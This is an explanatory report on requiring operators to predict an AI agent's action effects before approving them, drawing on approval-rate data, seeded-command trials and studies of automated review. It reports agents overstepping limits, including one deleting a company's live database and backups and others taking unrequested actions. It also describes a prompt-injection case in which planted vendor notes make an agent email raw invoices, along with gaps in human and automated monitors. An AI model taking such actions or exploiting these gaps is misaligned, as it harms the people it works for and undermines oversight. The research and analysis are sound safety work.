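# Requiring operators to predict an AI action's effects before they authorize it

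## What would it mean to require a prediction before approval?

A prediction requirement is a rule that makes a person's approval of an AI system's action valid only if that person has shown they can predict what the action will do. It would apply to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools to take actions such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or moving money. Many agents already stop before certain actions and wait for a person, the operator, to approve or refuse. The operator may be the end user, a software developer or an employee assigned to review actions. The prediction requirement would add a test of whether the operator knows what the approved action will do, which the usual arrangement lacks.

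### How an approval interrupts an agent

An agent is built around a language model, which only produces text. To act, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details, such as the exact command to run or the recipient and body of an email. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, executes it and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call. The approval step comes after the model writes a call and before the software executes it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, notes in its documentation that this software enforces the permission rules. Instructions to the model affect what it tries to do but not what the software allows.

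The same documentation reproduces a typical prompt, headed "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands). It shows a short description, "Run the test suite", followed by the command, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The operator can answer yes, yes without being asked again for commands of that form, yes with a switch to automatic review, or no. Choosing "don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, so one keystroke can authorize commands the model hasn't written yet. The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project keeps under the name *test*, and the prompt doesn't show that script.

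*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. Some show little more than "Allow this action?" Others show the raw command, which a technical user can judge but most other people cannot. The most detailed displays, such as a line-by-line view of changes to a file, accompany file edits and whole plans, while the most common prompt is a single line of command text. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that there always be a human in the loop "with the ability to deny tool invocations", which is true even of an operator who clicks yes without reading.

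People now review fewer AI actions. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic says this reviewer blocks changes to production systems, mass deletion in cloud storage and many similar steps unless the user has clearly authorized them, and it warns against using the mode to replace review of sensitive operations. So the decisions left to people are increasingly the ones where a mistake could do harm.

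### The nightly job

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up its customer database. The agent finds 12,000 records of customers who have not logged in for two years and describes them as "unused". At four in the afternoon, it asks to run one command that deletes them from the live database, which the website and the billing system use. The operator reads database commands fluently, and this one names the right table and has a date condition that matches the description. The company also keeps a backup on another server. The prompt does not mention that a scheduled job makes the backup match the live database at two o'clock every morning, deletions included.

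An operator who understands only the command will correctly expect it to delete 12,000 records. They will also expect to be able to restore the records from the backup if something turns out to be wrong, but that will be possible for only ten hours. Suppose some of the "unused" customers pay by annual invoice and have never had a reason to log in. If a colleague in billing notices the mistake at five that afternoon, the company can still restore their records, but by the next morning both copies will be gone. Skill with database commands would not have helped the operator foresee this, because it depends on the backup schedule and on what "unused" means at this company. If the backup had kept a dated copy for each of the last thirty days, the same command would have caused an inconvenience at worst.

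The example is invented, but a real company has lost its data and backups together. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of a company that runs software for car rental firms, causing a 30-hour outage. The founder, quoted in PC Gamer, said that it took "a single API call", meaning one request to the company's infrastructure provider. The provider later helped repair the damage. The agent acted on its own, so the case illustrates how much one action can affect but provides no evidence about how operators approve actions.

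### Three things an operator might predict

"Predicting what the AI will do" can mean three quite different feats, and a person may be good at one and hopeless at another.

One kind of prediction is about the model's behavior, such as which action the agent will propose next, whether it will stop at an obstacle or work around it, and whether it will stay within the request. In the database case, someone might ask whether the agent will move on from customer records to old invoices.

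Another is to predict what the proposed action will change directly, in this case which records will disappear. Reading the command is often not enough to tell. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command, but what "clean" does is defined in a file in the project. The operator sees the same command whether that file says to delete a folder of build output, which the rebuild will recreate, or the source code and its entire history.

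An action also has effects that follow from the direct change in its setting, such as the overwritten backup or the invoices that nobody sends. These effects can depend on later events, like the nightly job, or on earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Partway through, instructions that an attacker has planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to fill a file called report.csv with the raw invoice rows. Its next request is to email that file to the auditor. The user allows the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. An operator could perfectly predict the direct change, that the auditor will receive report.csv, and still miss that the company is about to disclose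 data the user said must stay inside. Hossain and colleagues distinguish such cumulative violations from local ones, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, which an attentive person can spot in the proposed call itself.

Operators mainly need to predict an action's direct changes and their consequences, because those are what they authorize. Someone could foresee the agent's next ten moves and still know nothing about the backup. Predicting the agent's behavior matters when one approval covers many actions, as when the operator selects "don't ask again" or approves a whole plan. A related problem, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), is that the prompt "allow this action?" doesn't show people what authority they are lending. In the invoice case, the planted note works by getting the agent to use the user's permission to email the auditor.

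### Schulman's leash

In December 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a clear early statement of the idea that approval should depend on understanding. His short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), considered a future in which AI outperforms people at nearly every job and companies have strong economic reasons to let it make their decisions. Some people had proposed pausing development; Schulman suggested building capable systems that limit their own autonomy. He called this limit a leash, but conceded that the word was slightly off because the model itself would enforce the restriction. Before any consequential action, the AI would have to get a human's approval, and this "isn't just like pressing 'Okay.'" The person would have to understand the rationale for the action and its costs and benefits. The AI might first have to teach the person the relevant background,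 and perhaps quiz them to check that they had learned it.

His examples of consequential actions were a transaction of sufficiently high value and a decision that significantly affects someone, such as firing them. Later systems needed a working definition of such actions. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a design for agents that work alongside people, a model checks each proposed action against a list of criteria. Human approval is required if the action is irreversible or hard to undo, could affect safety, privacy or important data, or could affect other people in any significant way. It is also required in doubtful cases. Deleting customer records meets several of these criteria.

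Schulman thought that the leash had immediate uses, for instance against phishing, when an assistant is about to spend its user's money or give credentials to another website. He also called the proposal "deeply flawed in its own ways" and expected a lot of pressure to get rid of it because it slows things down. He thought the most serious flaw was political. Once regulators took an interest, they would feel pressure to stop AI from doing things that it should be able to do. He gave the example of the New York subway, where trains still have conductors because, he said, their union lobbied for it. If every occupation did the same, the public would lose many of the benefits of AI.

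In the 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether companies that kept people in the loop would lose to faster companies that didn't. Schulman replied that, if so, there would have to be regulation, and either every country or all the model providers would have to agree to it. He added that companies run by AI might do better most of the time but occasionally fail in a big way, which would give their owners a practical reason to keep people involved.

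Ordinary practice at the time required much less of the operator. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the same period by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats human approval as "a standard way to limit egregious failures". In their example, a user wants ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that the agent has bought a plane ticket to Japan. If the agent had been required to ask first, the user could have stopped the purchase. Shavit and colleagues write that the company deploying the agent has to make sure users have enough context to understand the implications of what they approve, and that this gets harder when users must hurry through many approvals. They leave the remedy as an open question, but mention minimum review times as one way to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". In the database case, though,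 the operator could spend longer on the review and still not learn about the nightly job.

Schulman's quiz goes further, but it also has a gap, because the AI requesting permission both explains the action and writes the quiz. If the AI has no information about the nightly job, neither the explanation nor the quiz will mention it, and the operator will pass and still lose the backup. Asking about effects directly is useful because a person can understand a rationale thoroughly and still be wrong about what will happen.

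### Three forms of the requirement

A company could adopt the requirement in at least three forms, and they differ most in what each treats as failure.

The form of this requirement that adds the least daily work is qualifying operators in advance. Candidates forecast the effects of sample actions in the kind of system they will oversee, and only those who score above a pass mark can approve actions. Those who fail may not approve any action, however harmless. Qualified operators can still approve actions in seconds, but they may do so without considering facts specific to the system. Even an operator with an excellent score may not know the company's backup schedule, or may not think of it when approving an action.

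A company could instead require a recorded forecast for each action. Before the software accepts an approval, the operator writes down what will change, ideally with probabilities. For example, the operator might write that 12,000 records will be deleted and that there is a 95% chance the company could restore them at noon tomorrow if needed. A missing forecast, or one too vague to check, voids the approval. Unless the company has an independent estimate for comparison, it discovers a wrong forecast only after the action has run, when it is too late to block it. The company can still count the error against the operator, who loses the authority to approve actions after enough bad misses. Standard methods exist for scoring probabilities against outcomes. The requirement also does not stop an operator who correctly forecasts a disaster and approves the action anyway, so the company needs another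 safeguard against that failure of judgment.

The third form, a comprehension check on each action, asks the operator specific questions before the action runs. If the operator answers incorrectly, the action waits until they or somebody else gets the answers right. Programmers have already built small versions for code. *PR Quiz*, by the developer dkamm, starts when a reviewer approves a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a program. A model writes a multiple-choice quiz about the changes, and the reviewer must pass it before the code can go out. By default, the reviewer gets three attempts and ten minutes, and changes of fewer than 100 lines don't trigger a quiz. Exempting small changes saves reviewers trouble, but a short change can still be dangerous, since the command that deletes 12,000 customers fits on one line.

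*PR Guard*, by the developer ym2132, uses a model to ask a change's author three questions and judge whether the replies show understanding. The developer acknowledges that people can have another AI answer for them, and wonders how well the tool would work in a large program where a change in one file affects distant parts. The nightly job is an example of the second problem. A model that bases its questions on the text of a change can test only for effects it can identify from that text or from its general knowledge.

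The closest proposal in the policy literature is *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which would have the people responsible for a piece of research or development at an AI company explain it to independent human auditors. If they fail to show that they understand it, development of that piece stops until they can, and repeated failures bring heavier consequences. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for the most advanced AI that sets such a condition in advance. Their audits cover whole contributions, while a prediction requirement would cover single actions, but in both cases work can continue only if people show that they understand it. A spoken explanation to a person is also harder to delegate to a chatbot than a web form is.

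For the database, one question would be enough: "If you find out at noon tomorrow that these records mattered, where will you restore them from?" But whoever writes that question and marks the answer has to know about the nightly job already.

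## What do people do now when an agent asks for approval?

Operators today are rarely asked to predict an action's effects. They get a prompt containing a command, and they almost always approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement with usage data and experimental results, reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic published the figures to justify its new default, auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. OpenAI had introduced a similar option for its coding agent Codex in April, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a safer default. Anthropic's figures come from an interested party, but there is little other evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers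 have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real work.

### The 97% approval rate

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether operators review commands carefully or approve them out of habit. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 proposed commands deserve refusal. An operator who reads every command and refuses those 30 will approve 97%, and so will one who refuses 30 at random. Anthropic grants that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. It still takes users' approval rate as a sign that many click reflexively, partly because users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

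The contrast is suggestive, but attention is not the only difference between plans and commands. A plan covers a whole piece of work and leaves room for taste, so a user may reject one just to get a different one. Few people have such preferences about a command that lists files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes better signs of rubber-stamping, which means approving without an evaluation that could have led to refusal. These include review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, and failure to notice deliberately planted errors.

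Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of these rules are very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw.

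*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command that gave little idea of its effect on the files (a few cases involved both). The reports can't show how often prompts work, because users don't file one after refusing a bad command.

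Experienced users let Claude Code run longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a news report on an earlier Anthropic study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a change in the form of oversight, but warns that approval of each action "is already showing strain". Interrupting works when an agent drifts off course slowly, but users can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, as the one at PocketOS did.

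### One dangerous command among the routine ones

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous could run. In this report, a seeded test is a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, placed among real requests.

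Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People had refused 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so adding testers like these as a second check would have stopped very few more. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Chance can't explain a gap that wide, but it is less clear what the 13.6% measures. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no customers to lose, and some may have assumed that anything in a test environment was disposable. Engineers would probably refuse more often if the command targeted their own company's database. But other features of the trial should have made refusal more likely than in ordinary work. People who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful, and the danger was visible in the command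 itself, so nobody needed to know about a nightly backup job to spot it.

The vendor recorded only the decision, so the trial can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it but didn't understand it. The decline over a session suggests that attention was the problem, since people don't forget what commands mean over fifty prompts. But each tester saw just one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been overrepresented among those who had answered fifty prompts by the time the command appeared. Randomizing when the command appeared would have reduced that risk, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

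A fair comparison with auto mode would also need the false-alarm rates on both sides, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The announcement doesn't give them for this trial. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of those misses, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic had gathered the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so some operators do catch such actions. The post concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

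The evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from the trial. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. An unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

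Users chose their own mode, though, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems raise more false alarms about auto mode sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions falls even if auto mode prevents no harm. The figures do show that serious unrequested actions get past manual approval in real work as well as in a test, but they can't establish that switching modes would have prevented the harm.

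### What the automated check misses

Auto mode doesn't reliably catch dangerous actions, so operators still have effects to predict. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which things the agent may touch or how much is at risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). One reason is that it doesn't review edits to files inside the project, which made up over a third of the actions. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70% of those it should have stopped and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

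Ji and colleagues caution that ordinary work looks very different from their test, so the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also strengthened the check since then. After a round of attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the check's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

In a second independent test, Wu and colleagues gave a coding agent 682 tasks that could easily lead it to do harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of them with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval step. In another 102 tasks, the harm was hidden inside a program that the user asked the agent to run, and the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the check, so they didn't test the product as sold. But the main reason the check missed harmful actions would affect any reviewer who sees only the command, including a human.

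Auto mode did far better against hijacking. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to take over Claude models with instructions hidden in web pages and other content, and none succeeded. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation of the hijacking result. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a software package whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package.

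None of these tests included human reviewers, so they don't show that people would do better. On problems like AmPermBench's, people have at least one advantage, because a user who wrote an ambiguous request knows what they meant.

### Approving more than they asked for

The evidence so far concerns people who write software, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

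Yan compared three permission designs. In one, 34 people approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to 44 people. The remaining 35 first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

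Standing rules gave the weakest protection, even though people write them calmly and in advance. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those who had a model filter actions first and 39.6% for those who set standing rules. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the model-filtered group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

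This happened because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out under this design, 133 followed a human approval and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when prompted.

| Overreach action | Person decides everything | Model filters first | Person writes rules first |
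|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column needs careful reading, because people in the rules group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". The private information row therefore excludes those who chose "never", which would leave a more permissive group. But this exclusion can't fully explain the higher approval rates. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 people saw the prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% among people who decided on everything.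 Yan's data don't establish the cause. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so they seem not to have noticed the difference.

Approving a lounge pass may also not be a mistake. Some people may be pleased that the assistant thought of it, and the $25 wasn't real money in the simulation. Better evidence of error comes from questions Yan asked beforehand. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never take a certain action and later, under an "ask" rule, got a prompt for that action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

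A prediction requirement would probably have changed little in this study. The prompt had already told people that the assistant would spend $25 on a lounge pass, so they could have forecast the direct effect perfectly and still clicked yes. They failed to compare that effect with what they had asked for.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people supervise an agent on websites with dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they may not want, such as a pre-ticked consent box. The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Each of the 16 tasks contained a different dark pattern. Participants supervised by watching recordings, where letting the video play counted as approval and skipping the task counted as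 refusal.

Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when supervising the agent, but their published rates show higher avoidance in only ten tasks, equal avoidance in four and lower avoidance in two. Some of the improvement was probably due to the agent. In an earlier phase without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors did worst on those same five, avoiding the pre-ticked box 80% of the time but unnecessary account registration only 25% of the time. People working alone also did worst on these five, and did worse than supervisors on four of them. Supervision may therefore have helped, but supervisors still failed often at the points where the agent would ask them to decide.

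Participants also seemed to notice less when supervising an agent. They reported seeing no manipulation after 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks they did alone. In a study this small, that difference could easily be chance, but the interviews are more informative. Several people had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling. Supervisors mostly stepped in when the agent surprised them, for instance by accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and otherwise let it continue. They often avoided a manipulation without identifying it, because they had stopped the task.

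### Why people say yes, and what a forecast could change

Part of the explanation is habituation, the fading of a response to a frequent signal that rarely matters, which computer security researchers knew about long before agents existed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) concludes from their work that displaying a permission request doesn't ensure that people understand it, and that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. Yan, citing a 2012 study of Android phones, likewise notes that people may overlook or misunderstand the permissions they grant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending that person more actions to approve can make the whole system less safe, because the dangerous action arrives after hundreds of harmless ones. This result comes from a model rather than from observing people, but it is consistent with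 the decline that Anthropic measured.

A written forecast would interrupt the habit of approving every prompt with the same keystroke, because each prompt would need a different answer. But at a minute each, forecasts for a hundred prompts would take more than an hour and a half of the working day, and people would soon paste in stock answers. The requirement could counter habituation only if operators saw few prompts. Qualifying operators in advance wouldn't help, because someone who passed an exam in March can be just as tired of prompts by June.

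Unlike habituation to prompts, automation bias concerns the machine itself. It is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation without looking for or weighing other information. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 36 people who worked with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran checks that were too general to reveal the problem. In earlier interviews, one user described what happens after an AI proves reliable: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

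A prediction requirement looks most promising here. Operators who write down what they expect a command to do before reading the agent's description can then compare the two. If they read "removes unused records" first, they will probably just repeat it. A better display might also help, and Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers and four approval screens.

Some inattention is reasonable because harm is rare. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that reading each one properly takes ten seconds. Finding a single dangerous command then takes almost three hours of reading, which is worthwhile for a company's live database but not for a folder of scratch files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners already watch an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task feels, how much they trust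 the agent, and how tired or busy they are. The weakness of this approach is that nobody looks closely at a dangerous action that feels safe. In the database example, the deletion felt safe because there was a backup.

Rarity may also help explain why Yan's participants refused so much more often than Anthropic's testers. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants who had to decide on every action saw a doubtful request every few prompts. They refused about 60% of those requests. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. The people, prompts and work also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

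Predicting effects can give operators practice on harmless actions, even though harmful ones remain rare. Every command that runs has some effect, so an operator who predicts effects finds out many times a day whether they were right. An operator who only approves actions may not learn for a year that they had stopped paying attention. Seeded tests give the same kind of feedback more directly, if someone tells operators which ones they missed.

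Requiring a forecast would help least with attentional tunneling, and might make it worse, because predicting what an action will change keeps the operator focused on the action the agent chose. Tang's participants could have predicted which product the agent was about to buy without looking at the others on the page. An operator could correctly forecast that 12,000 customer records will disappear, and even that the backup will be gone by morning, without asking why the agent doesn't mark the records as inactive instead.

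## How well can people predict what an AI system will do?

Choosing "don't ask again" or approving a whole plan makes sense only if the operator can roughly predict the agent's behavior. Researchers have tested how well people predict AI systems for years, mostly with systems much simpler than agents, such as programs that label movie reviews, rank social media posts or answer yes-or-no questions. People predict some of these systems very well and others hardly better than chance.

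### Two ways to test a prediction

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the usual tests of whether an explanation of a model helps people understand it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what change to the input would produce a different output. Most later researchers use a simpler version, in which the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output.

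Both tests can be applied to the agent that proposes to delete 12,000 "unused" customer records. In a forward test, the operator might predict what the agent will do if the database rejects the command. In a counterfactual test, the operator might predict whether the agent would still have listed a customer who never logs in but paid an invoice last month. The counterfactual test is more useful here, because an operator who can answer it knows what the agent counts as "unused".

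Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates and two small neural networks. One network labeled movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. If a model is usually right, people can predict it well by working out the right answer themselves, without knowing anything about the model. This had made earlier tests too easy, so Hase and Bansal chose examples on which the model was wrong half the time.

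Before seeing explanations, the students predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. They predicted again with explanations from one of five methods. LIME, which lists the words or facts with the most influence on an output, gave the best result, raising accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. But only two of the twenty comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain, and chance alone would produce about one. Hase and Bansal also found no sign that students gave higher ratings to the explanations that helped them.

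### What a model's own explanation adds

Researchers still use this design, in which someone predicts first without an explanation and then with one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) is a recent example. The explanations have changed, though, because language models can now generate reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to models' explanations of their own answers. Its measure, simulation precision, is the share of people's predictions that match the model's output. It counts only questions to which the explanation implies an answer, and people didn't always agree on which those were. Suppose a model says that whether one animal can outlive another depends on their lifespans. Some people thought this was enough to predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?",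 while others pointed out that it gives neither lifespan. To resolve this, Chen and colleagues told people to predict only what the explanation logically implies. An operator can't so easily skip the cases where an explanation implies no answer, because the agent will still act in them.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how accurately and how confidently people predict GPT-4's answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a gain of two percentage points in a sample this small is weak support for that.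 The volunteers' confidence rose much more than the small gain in accuracy justifies.

Volunteers did worst when the second question changed an assumption behind the first, for example by asking about a president instead of a king. They correctly predicted 36% of these answers without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Some explanations also misled people. In one, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that it would call police work dangerous. An operator has to make a similar inference when an agent that has behaved well on a test database starts work on the live one.

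Training models to give better explanations may not solve this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an experiment that used models instead of people as predictors. Five models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, read transcripts of a model making a mistake or behaving oddly, and judged what would have changed its behavior. The model's ordinary explanations didn't help them. After researchers trained the model to explain itself, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. People might react differently, but such explanations could mislead experienced operators most, because they would otherwise rely on their own better judgment.

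### Generalizing from a good answer

People usually form expectations of an AI system by watching it work. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to learn. According to that model, people are more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

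People expect someone who can do hard problems in a subject to be able to do easy ones. This is usually true of human experts, but less reliably true of language models. Llama-2 70B, for instance, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then failed a basic arithmetic question that people expected it to get right. Learning more can even make a model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first may correctly limit it to arithmetic, while users of the second may trust it with all of mathematics and get more wrong answers.

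To estimate the harm from misplaced trust, Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models. Let *b* be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that a model will answer a question correctly, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), which rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The weight α is how much more it matters to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. For someone who would use the model only when at least 99% sure, α is 99. Vafa and colleagues then divided the total by the highest possible score, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

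GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when α was 1 and the worst when α was 99. This is the study's best-known result, but it is fragile. The scores at the higher setting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they were based on the small model's estimates of what people would believe, not on people's own answers. The finding that all eight scores were low is more solid. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model gets wrong, so these scores imply that people would give each model, weak or strong, about a 61% or 62% chance of correctly answering questions it was going to fail.

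These models are now old, and current ones make fewer elementary mistakes. But this also gives operators fewer chances to learn where mistakes occur. An operator who has watched an agent carry out a difficult database migration may reasonably conclude that it can also identify inactive customers, and nothing in the migration will have shown otherwise.

### Available, compact and aligned

The largest recent experiment produced more hopeful results. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Participants first looked at a feed ranked by their algorithm, with no description of how it worked. They then practiced predicting which of two new posts it would rank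 higher, with feedback after each guess, before making more predictions without feedback. Popowski and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that people would predict an algorithm well only if it met three conditions.

An algorithm is *available* if the idea behind it comes readily to mind. One algorithm ranked posts by the share of their punctuation that was commas. This rule is simple but not available, because people looking at a feed think of likes, dates and rudeness, and few think of commas.

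A *compact* algorithm follows what a person would regard as a single idea. One algorithm that wasn't compact ranked posts by how well or how badly written they were, depending on whether a post had more than the median number of likes. Each rule is easy to understand, but a person wouldn't see the two as one idea.

The third condition, *aligned*, means that the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. In discussions of AI the word usually refers to human values, but it doesn't here. One algorithm ranked posts by how caring they were, using a language model that was only moderately good at recognizing care. A participant could work out that the algorithm favored caring posts and still make wrong predictions, because it would rank some caring posts low.

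Participants were right 85% of the time with the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time with the other twenty. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the twenty. Meeting only one or two conditions produced no statistically reliable benefit. The algorithm's internal complexity mattered little. Participants could predict a ranking based on writing quality as judged by GPT-4o, a very large language model, but not one based on a count of first-person pronouns.

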